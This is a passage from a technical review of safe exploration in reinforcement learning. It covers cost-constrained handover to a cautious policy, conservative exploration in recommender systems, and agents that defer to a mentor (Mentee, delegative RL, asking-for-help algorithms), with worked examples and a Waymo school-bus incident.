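The guarantee assumes that the agent eventually reaches every state from every other, whatever policy it follows. The GLIE convergence theorem makes a weaker assumption, but both rule out traps. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether the weaker assumption is enough for conservative exploration that continues indefinitely. They also assume that the company knows how well its baseline performs, which is plausible for a policy it has used for years.

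### Handing over to a safe policy

A safer approach is to check before each action whether the agent could still retreat afterwards without exceeding a limit on harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* with an algorithm named SOOPER. It measures harm separately from reward, so a high reward can't offset it. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total harm in each episode and supplies a cautious policy that stays within it. This policy might come from a simulator or old data.

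At step t, the agent proposes an action a in state s and checks whether

C + γ^t Q(s, a) < d.

C is the cost so far in the episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking a and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. The agent makes this forecast with a learned model of its environment, adding a penalty wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. The factor γ^t discounts later costs. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy until the episode ends.

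Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. It considers a shortcut, and the discounted forecast for the shortcut and the retreat together is 5. The total is 9, so it takes the shortcut, which raises its incurred cost by 1 to 5. It then considers another shortcut, with a forecast of 6. The total would be 5 + 6 = 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The retreat should stay within the limit, because the earlier forecast of 5 included 4 for it.

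The agent learns between episodes by practising in its model. A practice run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid a handover when it can do better without one. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Data from those places make the model more certain and the forecasts less pessimistic, so the check allows more actions in later episodes.

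Wendl and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also proved that the average regret per episode falls towards zero. Both results rest on strong assumptions:

- The cautious policy meets the limit in every environment that the agent initially considers possible.
- The true environment always lies within the model's margins of error.
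- The environment, rewards and costs change smoothly with the state and action, and the designer knows bounds on how fast they change.
- The randomness in the environment follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance.

The tested version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which doesn't guarantee that the margins are wide enough. In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy was trained on slightly wrong physics, and the agent then learned with the correct physics. SOOPER still stayed within the limit in all five and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within it. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from camera images and when the cautious policy came only from recorded data.

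They also ran it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's reward roughly doubled during training, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

A limit on expected cost still allows some disasters. Without discounting, if a disaster has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, the agent may cause one in up to 1% of episodes. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in 300 episodes is 95%. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ at 0.99, a disaster at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the total, so the limit would allow one in every episode. A designer can choose a lower limit or a γ closer to 1, but the cautious policy must also meet the stricter requirement.

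The method also assumes that each episode begins with a reset, which is possible after a car hits a tyre but not after it goes over a cliff. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets, and limits on the probability of entering particular states, to future work. To avoid a state it can't recover from, the agent needs a cost function that identifies that state, a model that is uncertain wherever it might be wrong about it, and a cautious policy that already avoids it.

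### Trying new items without falling below a threshold

Safety rules can also stop an agent from trying anything new. A music service, for example, adds songs that its old policy could never have recommended, so its log has no data on them. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) first trained policies that had to pass the lower-bound test of Thomas and colleagues, with a threshold of 95% of the old policy's reward. The test counts the missing rewards of new items as 0. In a simulation with 800 old films and 200 new ones, the policies never fell below the threshold, but they hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the old policy was worse than random.

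Their remedy is to deploy several policies in turn and apply the threshold to their average reward. If the first earns 1.09 times the old policy's reward, the second needs only 2 × 0.95 − 1.09 = 0.81 times that reward for the average to be 0.95. As in a conservative bandit, high reward early on leaves more room to experiment later.

They tested this on choosing labels for Wikipedia articles, where a fifth of the labels were new. The table shows how often each method chose a new label and, after the comma, its reward as a multiple of the old policy's.

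| Method | Poor old policy | Medium old policy | Near-optimal old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment | 9.1%, 1.09 | 3.2%, 1.10 | 1.1%, 1.04 |
| Five deployments | 10.8%, 1.03 | 6.7%, 1.01 | 2.4%, 0.97 |
| Old policy, with 5% random new labels | 5.0%, 0.99 | 5.0%, 0.98 | 5.0%, 0.98 |

Using five deployments gave new labels more chances than using one, but reduced reward. With the near-optimal old policy, 2 of the 30 runs fell below the threshold.

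The simplest method is for the agent to follow the old policy 95% of the time. If rewards are never negative, this guarantees at least 95% of the old policy's expected reward without a statistical test. It also gives every new label a known propensity. When the old policy was nearly optimal, an agent using this method tried new labels twice as often as one using the five-deployment method and earned slightly more. The adaptive method was better when the old policy had more room for improvement.

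Both approaches assume that a bad recommendation loses at most the reward the agent would otherwise have received, so neither is designed for traps, where a single action can do lasting harm. If one new item could do such harm, showing it 5% of the time would be reckless, regardless of the average reward.

### Exploring the edge of familiar territory

After deployment, an agent trained pessimistically on old data tends to stay where those data are plentiful, even when it could collect more. How much this matters depends on the task. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that weight predicted reward and certainty differently. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same after deployment, and the most optimistic did best when the physics and rewards changed.

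The paper's method therefore keeps a pool of policies, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic. At each step, a contextual bandit selects one for the current state, and the agent continues to train that policy on the new data. On simulated control tasks, the method earned the highest average reward of those tested, with the clearest advantage on changed tasks. But the bandit selects for reward and has no safety limit, so the agent may learn that an optimistic policy is dangerous only by running it.

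Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, instead send the agent to the edge of the region where its simulator is reliable. The designer chooses a moderate level of uncertainty. Training in the simulator then rewards the agent for moving towards places with that level, whether it starts from higher or lower uncertainty, and for moving along the boundary those places form. Without the second reward, the agent tends to stop at one point on the boundary and collect the same data repeatedly.

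The policy doesn't change after deployment, so engineers can test its behaviour thoroughly in advance. They can use the data it collects to improve the simulator and then train a new policy. Repeating this could gradually extend the familiar region.

The only test so far used a simulated robot moving on a flat surface, with a map of uncertainty that the researchers wrote by hand. The robot circled the uncertain area, rarely entered it, and then went to its goal before time ran out. An agent rewarded only for being near the area's boundary visited a small part of it. In problems with more than two dimensions, the boundary is a surface instead of a line, and the agent might follow a single loop and miss the rest.

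The analysis assumes that the agent's measure of uncertainty never understates the simulator's error and that the agent can't get permanently stuck. The designer has to set the chosen level below the point where mistakes become irreversible, but data from the familiar region may not reveal where that point is. For example, records of safe driving on a clifftop road don't show how close to the edge a car can go before it falls.

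## Leaving risky trials to a mentor

In deferral, an agent lets a trusted person or system, the mentor, choose the action at uncertain moments, and it learns from the choice and its result. For example, if a driving agent's records don't show how close to a cliff edge it can drive, someone who knows the road could take the wheel for that stretch. The agent still gets evidence about actions it would not have taken itself, but the mentor decides which ones.

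A deferring agent pursues reward and treats the mentor's actions as evidence about how to get it, whereas an imitating agent copies an expert and so rarely does better than the expert. Another alternative to deferral is a human veto, in which the agent proposes actions and a person blocks the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues consider a veto better if the person can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one. A mentor who takes over needs to know only one safe action, and doesn't have to recognise the dangerous ones.

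### How Mentee decides when to defer

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that works much like Inq but defers to a mentor where Inq would explore by itself. The more it expects to learn, the more often it defers. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates its probability for each possible environment, as Inq does.
2. It updates its beliefs about the mentor. Mentee also has a probability for each policy the mentor might follow, and revises these only after steps on which the mentor chose the action.
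3. It calculates the expected information gain. For each number of steps m, Mentee predicts what the mentor would do over m steps and what would happen, then works out how far the results would shift both sets of beliefs on average.
4. It turns these expected gains into a probability of deferring, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the mentor acts. If not, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

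The probability of deferring is

β = Σ_m Σ_k min(1, ηV_{m,k}/m) / (m²(m + 1)),

where k runs from 0 to m − 1 and η is a constant that the designer chooses. V_{m,k} is the gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. The formula includes past expectations because some facts come to light only over several steps. If Mentee expects to learn a lot from ten steps of mentoring, that expectation stays in the formula for ten steps, which gives the mentor some chance of acting on all of them.

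If a bandit action gives a reward of 0 or 1 and the agent starts with no idea of its mean, the first trial has an expected information gain of about 0.28 bits. After 100 trials, half of them successful, the expected gain from one more trial falls to about 0.007 bits.

### What Mentee guarantees

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and so does any shortfall in its expected future reward compared with what the mentor would get from the same position.

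The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, and that Mentee does not become more farsighted over time. If Mentee kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would keep expecting, and on average getting, at least a fixed amount of information. It would then learn an infinite amount, which is impossible because it started with finite uncertainty. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, so it would notice if its own policy were worse.

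This aim is more modest than optimal behaviour in every environment, the pursuit of which leads to an agent's destruction or incapacitation. But the safety guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee may still destroy itself through an action it chooses if it misjudges a situation. The reward guarantee would still hold after such a disaster because, like asymptotic optimality, it judges the agent's behaviour only relative to what is possible from its current situation.

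### The grid experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the grid where the three other agents explored until they fell into traps. The grid also contained walls and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The nearest dispenser was at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Mentee initially assigned equal probabilities to each cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. For each cell, its model also included 15 possible mentor habits, one for every combination of the four directions. Exact planning would have taken too long, so the agents used random simulations to plan six steps ahead.

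Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than the three other agents and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The mentor avoided traps but did not seek out dispensers, so Mentee could outperform it by going to dispensers Mentee had already found. Mentee would probably have received even more reward with better planning, because its approximate planning made it slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

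The test favored Mentee because the mentor never made a fatal mistake, and Mentee's hypotheses included both the true grid and the mentor's true habits. Still, the test shows that a mentor can be useful despite being poor at the task.

### How this differs from a GLIE schedule

Mentee defers less often over time, just as an agent on a GLIE schedule makes fewer random choices, but its rate of deferral depends on what remains to be learned. Suppose an agent defers with probability 0.5/k while it waits for the k-th mentored trial of an action, which is roughly how the gain shrinks in the bandit, and the mentor always takes that action. The k-th trial then comes about 2k steps after the previous one, so the agent has about 1,000 trials after a million steps. Under the 0.5/n schedule, where n counts visits, it would make only about seven random choices. A schedule based on visits reduces exploration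 after each visit, even if the agent learned nothing from it. The expected gain also stays high in the rare situations that a decaying schedule can miss.

The mentor's role makes a larger difference, because deferral produces trials only of the actions the mentor chooses. This may keep fatal actions from ever being tried, but it may also exclude excellent ones.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

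Mentee's guarantee has no deadline and is relative to the position the agent is already in. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on regret counted from the start, so an agent that enters a trap can't meet it. Kosoy's example shows why the agent needs some help. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step and action b leads to a trap. In another, the two are reversed. An agent on its own can't find out which world it is in without risking the trap. If it delegates once and the advisor takes a, it knows that a is safe.

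The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It divides time into intervals and draws one hypothesis at the start of each, as in Thompson sampling, then follows the best policy under that hypothesis. It also removes hypotheses that have become very improbable. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor.

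The advisor must never take an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some fixed ε. It doesn't have to be good at the task. For example, in a bandit without traps, an advisor that picks at random meets both conditions, and the agent still comes close to the best possible reward.

The agent plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, where γ is the discount factor. If this horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations doubles and the bound on average regret halves. The main restriction is that the list of hypotheses must be finite. Lengthening it from ten hypotheses to a thousand makes the regret bound more than a thousand times larger. The numbers of states and actions must also be finite.

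*Musings on Exploration* recommends this kind of early deferral as a replacement for forced exploration. A commenter added that it can handle a trap that no evidence would reveal beforehand. Some hypotheses predict perfectly until a critical moment and then go wrong. An agent that delegates whenever its surviving hypotheses disagree about what is safe will delegate at that moment.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

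Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent can't ask about each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent applies what the mentor did in similar situations. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances over all T steps. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

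The paper proves that similarity alone is not enough to prevent catastrophe. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the situations into many sections and sets the safe action in each one independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average 0.0025% chance of catastrophe, some 450,000 of them leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding it.

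The positive result needs two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family that an agent could learn from ordinary feedback if mistakes were harmless. Second, when the mentor's action in one situation is used in a similar one, the extra risk must be at most proportional to how different the two situations are. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually need the same response.

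The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It draws a policy according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each mistake. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero. Its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's also falls to zero, because the similarity check is stricter on longer runs.

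This covers catastrophe but not reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the method to problems where actions change later states, some errors are permanent and nothing resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so all the reward lost to a permanent error counts. In their proof, an action is harmful if it makes the agent's likely next states differ from those that would follow the mentor's action. An agent that does very little such harm visits nearly the same states as the mentor and earns nearly the same reward.

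The agent may have to ask the mentor a great many questions. If n features describe a situation, the upper bound on the number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 3% of a million steps for one feature and 53% for ten. With ten features, it would fall to 1% of steps only after 10^44 steps. This analysis assumes the agent starts with no data, and the authors expect that some initial data would reduce the number of questions considerably.

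### Making novelty look dangerous

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to fully general environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

A mentor takes over in two cases. In the first, a random draw with probability t^(−1/3) at step t starts a stretch of mentoring, and these stretches slowly get longer as t grows. In the second, the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. The expected number of these drops over the agent's life is finite. The random draws follow a preset schedule, as exploration does under GLIE, and they make mentoring frequent at first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor acts, by the formulas, on about 70% of steps around step one million and about 4%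 around step one trillion.

In return, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. Unlike Mentee, it also has a safety guarantee. If L is large enough, the agent's own choices are never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise. The argument reverses the one in which imagined heavens force an optimal agent to try everything. Here the agent can't rule out a world that works normally until the event first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. If it assigns that world a probability of 1%, an L of 199 is enough to lower the predicted value to −1 and bring in a mentor. The agent assigns less probability to such a world when the event takes longer to describe, and each extra bit of description doubles the L required.

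### When the mentor is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

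An agent that also learns from its mentor can repeat such an error long afterwards. Kosoy's agent is especially prone to this because it takes a single action by the advisor as proof that the action is safe. If an advisor once takes a reckless action without causing harm, the agent may repeat that action whenever doing so seems advantageous.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if none exists. The mentor has to be good at avoiding disaster but can be mediocre at everything else. Having several mentors helps only partly, because although Ebtekar and Cohen's agent matches the best mentor's performance, its safety guarantee no longer covers an event once any mentor has caused it. A mentor may also have to take over in a situation it would never have got into, as when a careful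 driver takes the wheel halfway through a skid.

### Actions that no mentor takes

Deferring to a mentor improves an agent's estimates of actions it doesn't take itself only if the mentor takes them. Mentee's predictions become accurate for its own policy and the mentor's, but the proof doesn't cover other policies. Kosoy's agent can find the best action because the advisor sometimes takes it, but if ε is 0.01, the advisor may take it only about once in 100 delegations from a given state.

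Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The handcuffs may keep it from achieving results that take more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that those mentors are safe. Mentee can take an action that no mentor has taken whenever it expects enough reward, which gives it more freedom but also means that it could destroy itself.

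Even for actions the mentor does take, hidden confounders can bias the agent's estimates if the mentor sees more than the agent does. The proofs avoid this by assuming that the mentor chooses based only on what the agent can also observe.

### Scarce attention and misplaced confidence

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day and defers as often as Mentee did on the grid would ask its mentor 670 questions a day. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) therefore assigns a penalty to each question. If the penalty is 1 for asking, 20 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5%. It should sometimes ask below that level too, because it gets no feedback when it guesses, and the mentor's answer can help it with later cases.

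An agent can also get more use out of each answer. *SynAct* (2026) lets a language-model agent show an expert up to a fixed number of decision points. The agent picks the ones that seem most important, and the expert writes a reusable rule based on them. The agent then applies the rule only when a new failure matches the same pattern. In the experiments, the expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus.

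These methods all depend on the agent recognising when it needs help. Mentee, like Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, does this with calculations that no computer can carry out exactly. Plaut and colleagues' method needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and they describe finding one as a major open problem.

Practical substitutes are still unreliable. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained agents on familiar tasks without an expert, then gave them unfamiliar tasks and an expert who could take control, with a penalty for using the expert. They compared 23 ways of learning when to hand over control, in 19 simulated environments. None was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a policy trained directly on the test conditions.

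An agent that asks its mentor for help only when in doubt won't ask when it is confidently wrong. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms and Ebtekar and Cohen's algorithm therefore also call on the mentor at random times, even when the agent is confident. This is forced exploration in which the mentor chooses the action, and it can expose errors the agent has no reason to suspect.
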